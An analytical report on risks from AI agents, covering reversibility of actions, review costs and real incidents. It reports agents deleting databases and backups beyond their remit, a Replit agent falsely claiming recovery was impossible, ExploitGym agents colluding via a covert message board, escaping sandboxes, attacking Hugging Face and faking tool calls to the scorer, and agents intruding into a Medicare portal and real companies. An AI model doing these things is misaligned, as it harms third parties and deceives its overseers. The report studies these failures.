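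The report synthesizes existing research and conversations with people in industry, and Reid and colleagues call their selection of failures "selective rather than exhaustive". They ran no experiments to test whether failures are more frequent in the higher tiers. The scheme is still practical, because a company can find its tier in a few minutes, whereas nobody can yet tell it how likely two agents are to collude. The scheme also shows why testing the company's own agents is not enough once outsiders' agents are involved, since the provider can change its sales agent overnight without telling anyone.

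### When another component lowers the risk

The usual remedy for an unreliable component is to add another to check it, which makes the system more complex. Perrow warned that safety devices can themselves cause accidents. Whether a checker helps depends on how many errors it catches and how many it introduces.

Suppose the storage agent gets 1% of steps wrong. A checking agent catches and corrects 80% of these errors but also wrongly changes 0.5% of the correct steps. The error rate falls to about 0.7%. If the checker instead wrongly changes 1% of the correct steps, the error rate rises to about 1.2%. A checker can also become harmful as the storage agent improves. Once the storage agent gets only 0.1% of steps wrong, a checker that wrongly changes 0.5% of the correct steps raises the error rate about fivefold.

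Redundancy works in a similar way. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes having several agents do each small part of a job and accepting the answer they agree on. If three agents are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time, and with five agents about 0.1%. These figures don't hold if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that shared errors are common among copies of one agent. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on a third and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its success rate is 50% whether the company runs it once or takes the majority result of three runs. With a reliable test of the finished work, the company could instead keep any successful run, and three attempts would raise the success rate to 62.5%. The tasks on which the agent always fails would still need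 a different model or a person.

Agents that check each other also have to form their views separately. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases from teams of forecasting agents. In the first, agents criticised each other's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In the second, agents seeking consensus drifted towards the midpoint of their estimates. In the third, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Several agents in that team could have caught the error, but none had the job of checking for it.

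The effect of adding an agent also depends on what it is allowed to do. Suppose two agents each wrongly mark a folder for deletion 1% of the time, independently. If both must agree before a folder is deleted, they delete a wrong one once in 10,000 cases. If either can delete by itself, the rate is about 2%, twice that of a single agent. A company that adds a second agent for safety should therefore let it block deletions but not perform them.

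## Irreversibility: which actions cannot be undone

A second agent that can block deletions makes wrong ones rarer. When a wrong deletion still gets through, the damage depends largely on whether anyone can restore the folder. IBM's table has no row for recoverability, which is often harder to judge than it seems.

### What it takes to restore an earlier state

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have saved the earlier state in full, the actor must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

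If an agent deletes a payroll folder and nobody kept a copy, the company can't undo the deletion. If the storage provider has a copy that only its support staff can retrieve, the company may get its records back by the afternoon, but only with the provider's help. If the agent emails the salary list to a marketing firm, the company still has its own file and can delete the sent message, but the firm's staff may already have read the list.

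When exact restoration is impossible, compensation may still be enough, meaning a later action that makes up for the earlier one, such as a refund or a correction. The difference between the two can be small. Waghmare and Sufi created a table in a small database and then removed it. In some cases this left behind an empty internal table, so the database was not strictly the same as before, though hardly any company would mind.

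Restoring even a perfect saved copy can do damage if somebody has worked on the file since it was saved. Suppose the storage agent wrongly edits a contract on Monday and a lawyer adds a paragraph on Tuesday. If an engineer restores Monday morning's copy on Wednesday, this removes both the agent's mistake and the lawyer's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a text file. Restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A program that merged the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

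Whether an action is reversible can also depend on details that few users know. In the same set of tests, reopening a closed tab restored text typed into a plain box on a web page in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The setups differed in other ways, so the browsers may not explain the difference. Still, an agent's "close tab" tool can permanently delete a user's unsaved writing on some pages but not others.

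### Irreversible does not mean severe

A company that ranked an agent's actions only by whether it could undo them would guard against a misspelled name in an email more closely than against a shutdown of its online shop. Nobody can unsend the email, but the mistake hardly matters. Suppose instead that the agent disconnects the shop on the busiest day of the year. An engineer restores every setting six hours later, but by then the company has lost $300,000 in sales.

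The shop can restore its settings, but it cannot recover the sales it lost during the six hours. Any claim that an action is reversible therefore needs to specify which effects it covers. Waghmare and Sufi keep severity out of their classes for this reason, and warn that even an action that can be compensated for may do serious harm in the meantime.

### What a change of mind costs

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, started from a different problem, which is that users change their minds while an agent is working. An agent that has only searched for venues can easily switch from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. An agent that has already emailed the guests can't. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes:

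| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Doesn't change the world | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a later action gives an acceptable result | Cancelling a booking for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting unique data without a backup |

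"Idempotent" is a poor name for the class, and "read-only" would have been better. In computing, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once, and the paper's formula, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), expresses this. Deleting a file satisfies the formula, since a second deletion changes nothing further. An engineer who sorted tools by the formula instead of the verbal definition would therefore put permanent deletion in the safest class.

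Idempotence in the usual sense keeps a repeated request from taking effect twice, which is useful when a developer resets an agent. Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which often can't be reversed. Suppose the agent pays an invoice, and a developer then resets its context to the step before the payment. The agent has no record of having paid and may pay again. If the payment service recognises the repeated request and ignores it, the company pays only once, although it still can't take back the original payment.

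The paper's "reversibility ratio" is the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools

If 17 of the storage agent's 20 tools qualify, ρ is 0.85. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least a share 1 − ρ of an agent's steps will have unavoidable costs, or at least 15 steps in every 100 here. This doesn't follow, because ρ is based on the number of tools, not how often the agent uses them. The share would be zero if the agent only listed folders, and might be as high as 100% if it only deleted them.

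The paper's central result, the "irreversibility cost principle", concerns earlier actions that conflict with the user's new instruction. An idempotent action leaves nothing to undo, and undoing a reversible one usually takes little effort. A compensable action has a cost that no algorithm can avoid, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the new instruction in full. The proof takes a few lines because each case restates the definition of its class. The principle is still a useful reminder to engineers that a better model can't unsend an email, but that it can help to give tools an undo function or to leave permanent steps until last.

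Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for what to undo. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, goes back to the step before it, compensates for what it can and plans again from there. They tested this with DeepSeek-V3 on StreamBench, a set of simulated jobs in event planning, travel and publishing. A separate copy of the same model graded the results from 1 to 5.

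| Response to the change | Quality | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Continue under the new instruction, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the point of conflict gave about the same quality as a full restart and discarded far less work, but the test's design nearly guaranteed that difference. The user's change always arrived just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and always contradicted it, so the agent seldom had more than one step to discard. In simulations without a real model, where the change came very late, going back discarded 2.1 steps on average, compared with 7.7 for a restart.

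The quality result also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, going back to the conflict scored 2.07, below a full restart (2.48) and no better than ignoring the user (2.08). The tools were also simulated, so the results don't include effects on other people, such as a guest reading the wrong invitation and making other plans.

### Five classes for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi used their classes to draft ratings, with AI assistance, for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. An agent's software can look up a tool's class before each call and decide whether to ask a person.

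| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | The actor can restore the saved state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 7.3% |
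| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Never act without a person | 21.5% |

More than half of the tools that change anything (115 of 203) are in R4. The ratings describe what each tool could do at its broadest, so they don't show that agents' actions are irreversible that often. A tool the classifier doesn't recognise also counts as R4 unless a trusted server has supplied hints about its effects.

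The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4 because nobody can make the recipients forget it. A correction is enough for a wrong meeting time but cannot undo the leak of a salary list, so a fixed class for the "send email" tool will be too strict for the first case or too lenient for the second.

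MCP's hints about tools are a weaker guide. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something and whether it interacts with the outside world, but not whether someone could compensate for its effects. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their classes, 118 tools landed in a different class from the one they had assigned. Judged by their ratings, relying on the hints would have let 20 tools run without required approval and demanded unnecessary approval for 41.

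Those ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. For most of the sample he approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed, so Waghmare and Sufi rightly decline to treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy or independent agreement. Most strikingly, the sample included all 31 tools that the draft had rated R1 (restorable), but the review put only two tools in that class. Exact restoration is apparently hard to confirm once a reviewer asks who might have seen the change and who can reverse it.

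Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see where their software would have paused for approval. Attackers had reached their goal in 47 of these runs, and in 29 the researchers could link the success to a particular action. Their software would have paused before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simple rule of pausing before any write. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the software would have paused only slightly more often than the simple rule, 1,904 times compared with 1,895.

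But the improvement came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, not from the five classes. A web address can carry private data to the site's owner. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, their software missed all 11 additional cases and caught 18 attacks, the same number as the simple rule. The pauses were hypothetical, and a person might have approved the attacker's action anyway. Either rule would also have required frequent approvals from users. Of 770 ordinary jobs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval.

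### When a review pays for itself

A person should review an action if the review prevents more expected loss than it costs. Suppose the storage agent makes a mistake in 0.5% of its actions, and a careful review costs $20 of an employee's time and catches every mistake.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Does a review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copy of a folder | No | $20,000 | $100 | Yes |
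| Delete a folder that has a backup | Yes, for $500 | $500 | $2.50 | No |
| Send an email with a misspelt name | No | $1 | Half a cent | No |
| Disconnect the online shop | Yes, but the lost sales stay lost | $300,000 | $1,500 | Yes |

At these rates, a review pays only if a mistake would cost more than $4,000. Irreversibility matters because it turns a $500 mistake into a $20,000 one, but the $4,000 threshold applies to any loss, whatever its cause. A rule like the one for R4 would stop the agent from sending the misspelt email to a customer on its own, but this would protect the company from only a small loss.

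In general, if the agent errs with probability *p*, a mistake costs *L*, and a reviewer catches a share *d* of mistakes, a review that costs *c* is worthwhile when *p* × *L* × *d* > *c*. A tired reviewer who catches only one mistake in five reduces the benefit for the unique folder from $100 to $20, so the review only breaks even. Even a perfect review only breaks even if the agent errs just 0.1% of the time, because the expected loss from deleting the folder is then $20.

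Making the action reversible may be a better investment than reviewing it. If the provider can keep deleted folders for 30 days at $1 per deletion, and recovering one costs $500, the expected loss from deleting the unique folder falls from $100 to $2.50. The net gain is $96.50 after the $1 charge, compared with $80 for a perfect $20 review. But the 30-day copy helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Nobody had opened the payroll folder for three years when the agent deleted it, so the copy would probably have expired long before the former employee asked for her records.

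Expected loss is a poor guide when one mistake could bankrupt the company, because a bankrupt company can't make up the loss later. The company's figures may also leave out losses to others. If the $20,000 covers only a fine and legal fees, it doesn't include what the former employee loses when she can't prove her years of work.

### The value of waiting

A permanent action can pass this kind of test and still be a mistake if the company will soon know more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about whether to develop wild land. A developer who waits can still build next year, but one who builds today can't restore the wilderness if people turn out to value it more than expected. Keeping the choice open therefore has value, even to someone who isn't averse to risk.

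Suppose deleting a folder would save $150 in future storage fees, but there is a 0.5% chance that somebody needs it, in which case the company loses $20,000. Deleting it now has an expected value of $150 − $100, or $50. The payroll manager returns from leave in a month and will know whether anyone needs the folder. Waiting until then costs $5 in fees, but it lets the company delete the folder in the 99.5% of cases where nobody needs it and keep it otherwise, which raises the expected gain to about $144.

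If the company could recover the folder for $500, deleting it at once would be worth about $147, slightly more than waiting. If the payroll manager knew nothing about the folder, waiting would waste $5. The case for delay therefore depends on both whether the action is permanent and whether waiting brings new information. Delay can also have irreversible effects. An agent that waits for approval before shutting down an account that is leaking data may preserve the option to keep the account open, but it can't recover the data that leaks in the meantime.

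*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, 2018), which Waghmare and Sufi cite as a precedent for their own work, turns a similar idea into a training penalty. The method compares the states of the world an agent could still reach after an action with those it could have reached by doing nothing. The agent loses reward for every state that its action has made unreachable or harder to reach.

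For example, if an agent can keep or permanently delete each of ten files, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. All of them are reachable while every file exists. Deleting one file leaves 512 reachable, and deleting another leaves 256, so each deletion adds to the penalty. A cruder measure based only on whether the agent could return to the starting state would give its full penalty after the first deletion, and the agent would have no reason to spare the other nine files.

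It also matters that the penalty compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If it compared the present with the starting state instead, the agent would have a reason to prevent other people's irreversible actions. In one of the paper's test environments, a customer is about to eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt, and a badly designed penalty leads the agent to take the dish away.

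Like the classes of reversibility, relative reachability by itself doesn't measure what matters to people. In the example with ten files, deleting the payroll file removes the same number of combinations as deleting a temporary one. A developer could give some states more weight, but would have to know in advance which files were important.

Other researchers have tried to have agents learn from experience which actions are reversible. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) estimate the chance that an agent returns to its previous state within a fixed number of steps after an action. The agent receives a penalty for actions with a low chance of return, and if the outcome looks much worse than expected, the software restores the agent's previous state. In CliffWalking, a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8%.

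The experiments also showed that most of the improvement came from the ability to step back. In a simulated grid, the software can always provide this ability by resetting the agent's position. The experiments therefore don't address actions outside a simulation, where no such reset exists. Learning from experience would also be destructive there, since an agent would have to delete some unique folders to discover that they can't be recovered.

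### Backups within the agent's reach

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent then called recovery impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

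The agent's false statement was potentially more damaging than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand and lost data that he could have restored in full. He thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. According to a passage that The Stack quotes, apparently from Replit's documentation, a rollback does cover database changes. An agent's account of whether it can undo an action is therefore no substitute for testing the backup, ideally before an emergency.

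Later records of the case repeat the error. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data. A count of irreversible incidents based on such summaries would wrongly include this one.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and building a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything. Separating the databases makes a wrong deletion less likely, and better rollback reduces the damage if one happens.

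Backups can also be lost along with the data they protect, as happened at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, came across mismatched credentials during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its recent backups, so a single call removed both. The agent used an access token it had found during the task, and PocketOS hadn't realised how much the token allowed.

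PocketOS appeared to have saved its earlier state, but its backup was on the same volume as the database, so it protected against mistakes inside the database but not against the loss of the volume. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, but the deletion was not permanent. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, which also warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account.

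TechRadar's *'I broke something'* summarises a since-deleted Reddit post in which a developer described a similar loss. He had asked a Claude Code agent to work only on copies of his files. The copy folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed back to the originals. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files. It also destroyed the file contents stored in Git, the program that kept earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore what was in them. Nobody has independently confirmed the story, though the mechanism is plausible.

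Recovery can also come from records that nobody intended as a backup. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 deleted the developer Sebastien Guillemot's 700 GB home directory during a test of safeguards against deletion (Tom's Hardware, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*). Guillemot had no daily backup, but he pieced most of his data together from Git, session logs and other traces.

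These cases can't show how often agents' deletions are permanent, because a deletion that somebody quickly reverses rarely makes the news. They do suggest checking, for any backup, whether the credentials that can delete the original can also delete the copy, as they could at PocketOS. A company can prevent this by keeping a copy in a separate account that the agent can't access.

### Research on rollback

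Researchers have paid far more attention to what agents store than to how to reverse its effects. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, while only 27, or about 6%, offered any form of rollback. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information became corrupted, or what resources it required.

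Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on rollback, deletion and related subjects, so they probably found a larger share of it than a neutral search would have. This makes their low figure more convincing, even though the survey doesn't cover the whole field.

Not even these 27 systems would all help after a wrong deletion. Some correct a fact in an agent's memory, some compensate for a half-finished job, and some undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last group the rarest. Correcting the storage agent's memory so that it no longer lists the payroll folder as unneeded would prevent a repeat of the mistake but wouldn't restore the folder.

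Rollback also requires preparation when the agent acts. Suppose the storage agent saved a note in January that the legal team no longer needs its old contracts. By June, when somebody discovers that the note is wrong, the agent has deleted 400 folders. Unless it recorded which deletions relied on the note, the company has to check all 400. Ding and colleagues found that widely used tests of agents check whether an action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. Keeping such records therefore doesn't improve an agent's score.

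## How the four properties combine in real incidents

Even when nobody can undo a wrong action, the harm depends on how often the agent acts wrongly, how soon somebody notices and how far the effects spread. A simple illustrative calculation, not taken from any published scheme, gives each property one number. Open-endedness raises the chance of a wrong action, opacity raises the chance that nobody catches it in time, complexity raises the number of systems the error reaches, and irreversibility raises the loss that remains in each system after repairs.

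Say the storage agent carries out 1,000 tasks and acts wrongly in 0.5% of them. The company fails to catch 40% of these errors in time, each uncaught error reaches three systems, and each system loses $20,000 for good. The expected loss is

1,000 × 0.005 × 0.4 × 3 × $20,000 = $120,000

Halving any one of the four factors would halve the loss, so the company should apparently start with whichever is cheapest to reduce.

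### Why multiplying the averages can mislead

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently. But the errors that are hardest to notice may also spread furthest and do the most damage. The next table divides the five expected errors into four simple ones and one tangled one, and keeps all the averages the same.

| | Each of four simple errors | One tangled error | Average of the five |
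|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody catches it | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| Systems reached | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| Loss per system | $5,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss | $1,250 | $880,000 | $177,000 |

The total expected loss is now $885,000, more than seven times the first estimate. The correlation can also work in the company's favour. If the company checks large jobs closely enough to always catch the tangled error, but misses half of the simple ones, it still misses 40% of all errors, yet the expected loss is only $10,000. The company therefore needs to know which errors it catches, as well as how many.

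The factors can also affect one another. Opacity can let errors go unnoticed, which gives them time to reach more systems. Something like this happened in the largest of three incidents that came to light between July and September 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no internet access and no approved way to contact each other, but they could install software from a shared internal package server.

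According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began leaving notes for each other on this server in May, and later used it to reach the internet. On 4 July their activity overloaded the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Two days later, one of them found login credentials exposed online for users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 11 July, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

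Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories (OpenAI).

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident at OpenAI's offices for METR. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

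An engineer who rated these agents' open-endedness by their list of tools would have rated it low, because OpenAI had not given them access to the internet or to other agents. They gained the freedom to choose outside resources and partners by getting around the controls. Without the shared server, they would have had neither the message board nor their main route to the internet. OpenAI has since removed the server from that environment.

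Complexity made the attack much larger. After one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another posted it on the board, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. Agents also weakened each other's restraint. One stopped before running unauthorised code, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Without the board, the attack would probably have been smaller and slower, but it might still have happened, because a single agent found both the credentials and the first way to read the files.

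Opacity mattered even though the agents' reasoning was often readable. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. OpenAI had software for monitoring such reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had studied the incident by then, so the July version might have done worse.

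A day's warning would have been valuable because, once inside, the agents went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A daily check could easily have come too late.

A record of what an agent did can also be false. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command but had run another. These fakes were small experiments aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that they had missed better fakes.

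Hugging Face could see even less than OpenAI. It worked out that an AI agent was attacking it but didn't know which model the agent ran on, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports.

Engineers repaired much of the damage by replacing stolen credentials, deleting accounts the agents had created and rebuilding servers. But nobody can undo the disclosure of private data, some of which the agents copied into public datasets. If Hugging Face could have made those copies unreadable afterwards, the lasting loss would mostly have been the cost of the clean-up.

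### The Medicare portal

In mid-June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in Australia asked for some data and was refused. It then got into an old portal where Services Australia, the country's social services agency, kept statistics on Medicare, the public health system. The agent copied unpublished health statistics and internal files. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the data were aggregate figures, and the government believes the agent reached no personal information.

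OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a general address for reports of security flaws.

Opacity explains only the first part of the delay, the roughly eight weeks before OpenAI noticed. For the next 30 days, OpenAI knew what its agent had done but hadn't told the people affected. The government may have been slow too. Emails and texts revealed "delays and worries in Canberra", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). To shorten the whole delay, a company would therefore need a rule on whom to tell and when, as well as better monitoring.

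Faster detection probably wouldn't have prevented the copying, but it would have let Services Australia close the portal sooner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this enabled it to warn New South Wales within 48 hours about another improper access. Infobae doesn't specify whether the 48 hours began with the access or with its discovery, so the improvement is hard to measure.

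The incident would probably not have happened without open-endedness. An agent confined to a list of approved sources would have had to report that the figures weren't available, though it would also have been less useful for research.

Complexity seems to have mattered little, because the public accounts describe one agent and one portal. The disclosure was irreversible but apparently not severe. If the portal had held patients' records, the same agent could have caused far more serious harm by taking the same steps. The four properties don't cover how sensitive the data an agent can reach are, or how well their owner protects them.

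### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

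The models' task was to find a secret hidden in a fictional network, and they were told they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that provided the test environment.

In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

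The decisive fault was the open connection. If Irregular's environment had been sealed, the same models, given the same freedom, would have attacked only fictional machines. None of the four properties covers a misconfiguration like this, though complexity makes such errors easier to overlook. Here, two companies split responsibility for the tests, and neither knew the connection was open.

Open-endedness also contributed. The instructions didn't limit where a model could look for the secret, and Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept the model off the internet.

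Complexity also explains how the second incident harmed a security company that Mythos 5 had no information about. The company's software automatically installed new packages to scan them for malware, and running this one gave the model the company's credentials. The registry's security system removed the package, which stopped further installations but couldn't take back the credentials.

Anthropic had transcripts of all six runs from the start, but the evidence in them went unread for up to three months. It was easy to interpret: when Anthropic searched the transcripts, it found the three incidents by the following day. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

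Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well its models' behaviour fits what it intends. This interpretation favours the company and is only partly convincing. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

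All three models had broad freedom and unintended internet access, but they behaved differently when the evidence changed. Anthropic rightly warns that this was not a controlled comparison, since each model faced a different scenario. Still, the four properties alone would give no reason to expect any difference in behavior.

### Blocked tasks and the agents' aims

Most of these intrusions began after an agent got stuck. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent had received a refusal, and in two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model couldn't reach its intended target. OpenAI traced the first attempt to misuse its package server to a training task on 8 May, in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online files it couldn't open.

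OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The agents worked in the same kind of sandbox with access to the same server, so differences in their action spaces are unlikely to explain this gap.

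The agents' training also shaped what they did when stuck. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that both behaviors became more common as training went on.

The two investigations differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI emphasises attempts to look up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to work out the secret strings, but they expected the scorer to check how they had done so. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face couldn't have improved their scores. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

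An agent's instructions can also make a large difference to its behavior. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. That software may have restricted what the agent could do as well as what it tried to do, so a change in the agent's aims may not explain the whole drop.

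These findings suggest giving the agent an acceptable way to stop, a control that inspecting the four properties would miss. OpenAI now rewards models during training for reporting a broken task or asking for help. For the storage agent, this could mean counting a final report of "I couldn't free any more space safely" as a success.

Excess permissions fit the scheme more easily, though not fully. They enlarge the action space, but IBM's definition of open-endedness concerns the agent's freedom to choose, while the danger of a permission depends on what it allows. OpenAI had given many separate test runs the same credential for the package server. Agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw, and later used it to gain administrator access. A separate, narrower credential for each run would have made both steps harder without removing any tools.

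### Hindsight

Warnings are much easier to spot once we know what followed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals. But if one in every 300 strange alerts that a security team investigates precedes a break-in, somebody who starts from the break-in sees only that one, and would need to know about the other 299 to judge the team fairly.

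One decision looks poor even allowing for this. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, although they already knew that the agents had got around the intended limits. An internal team had seen similar behaviour in late May, yet the leaders who handled the server's failure in July didn't know about the message board. Colleagues hadn't passed the information on, and better visibility into the agents wouldn't necessarily have fixed that.

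Hindsight also affects how we judge what would have changed without each property. A long chain of events can be broken in many places, and each looks decisive when we examine it alone. Closing the shared server, running the monitor or stopping the June test might each have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But we can't conclude from this which one OpenAI should have chosen in May, when it had thousands of other possible failures to consider.

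Even the independent investigation has gaps. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions. They had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that the model lied, but weren't confident they could detect a lie.

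They also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Before the investigation, METR had published a post arguing that independent investigators should try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder.

### Incidents that nobody reports

These three cases aren't a representative sample of how people use agents. They all involve models that two large developers were training or testing, and in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases the usual safeguards were off. Both developers kept records they could search later. A small business that doesn't save its agent's traces could have a similar incident and never find out.

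The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and without that search Anthropic's three incidents might still be unknown. So the cluster of disclosures in mid-2026 doesn't by itself show that agents suddenly became more dangerous.

Anthropic's review at least gives the total number of runs, so a rate can be calculated: six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that rate is for models told to hack something in tests where they might have reached the internet, so it can't be applied to an agent that files invoices. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had also reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This is reassuring, although the company was searching its own data.

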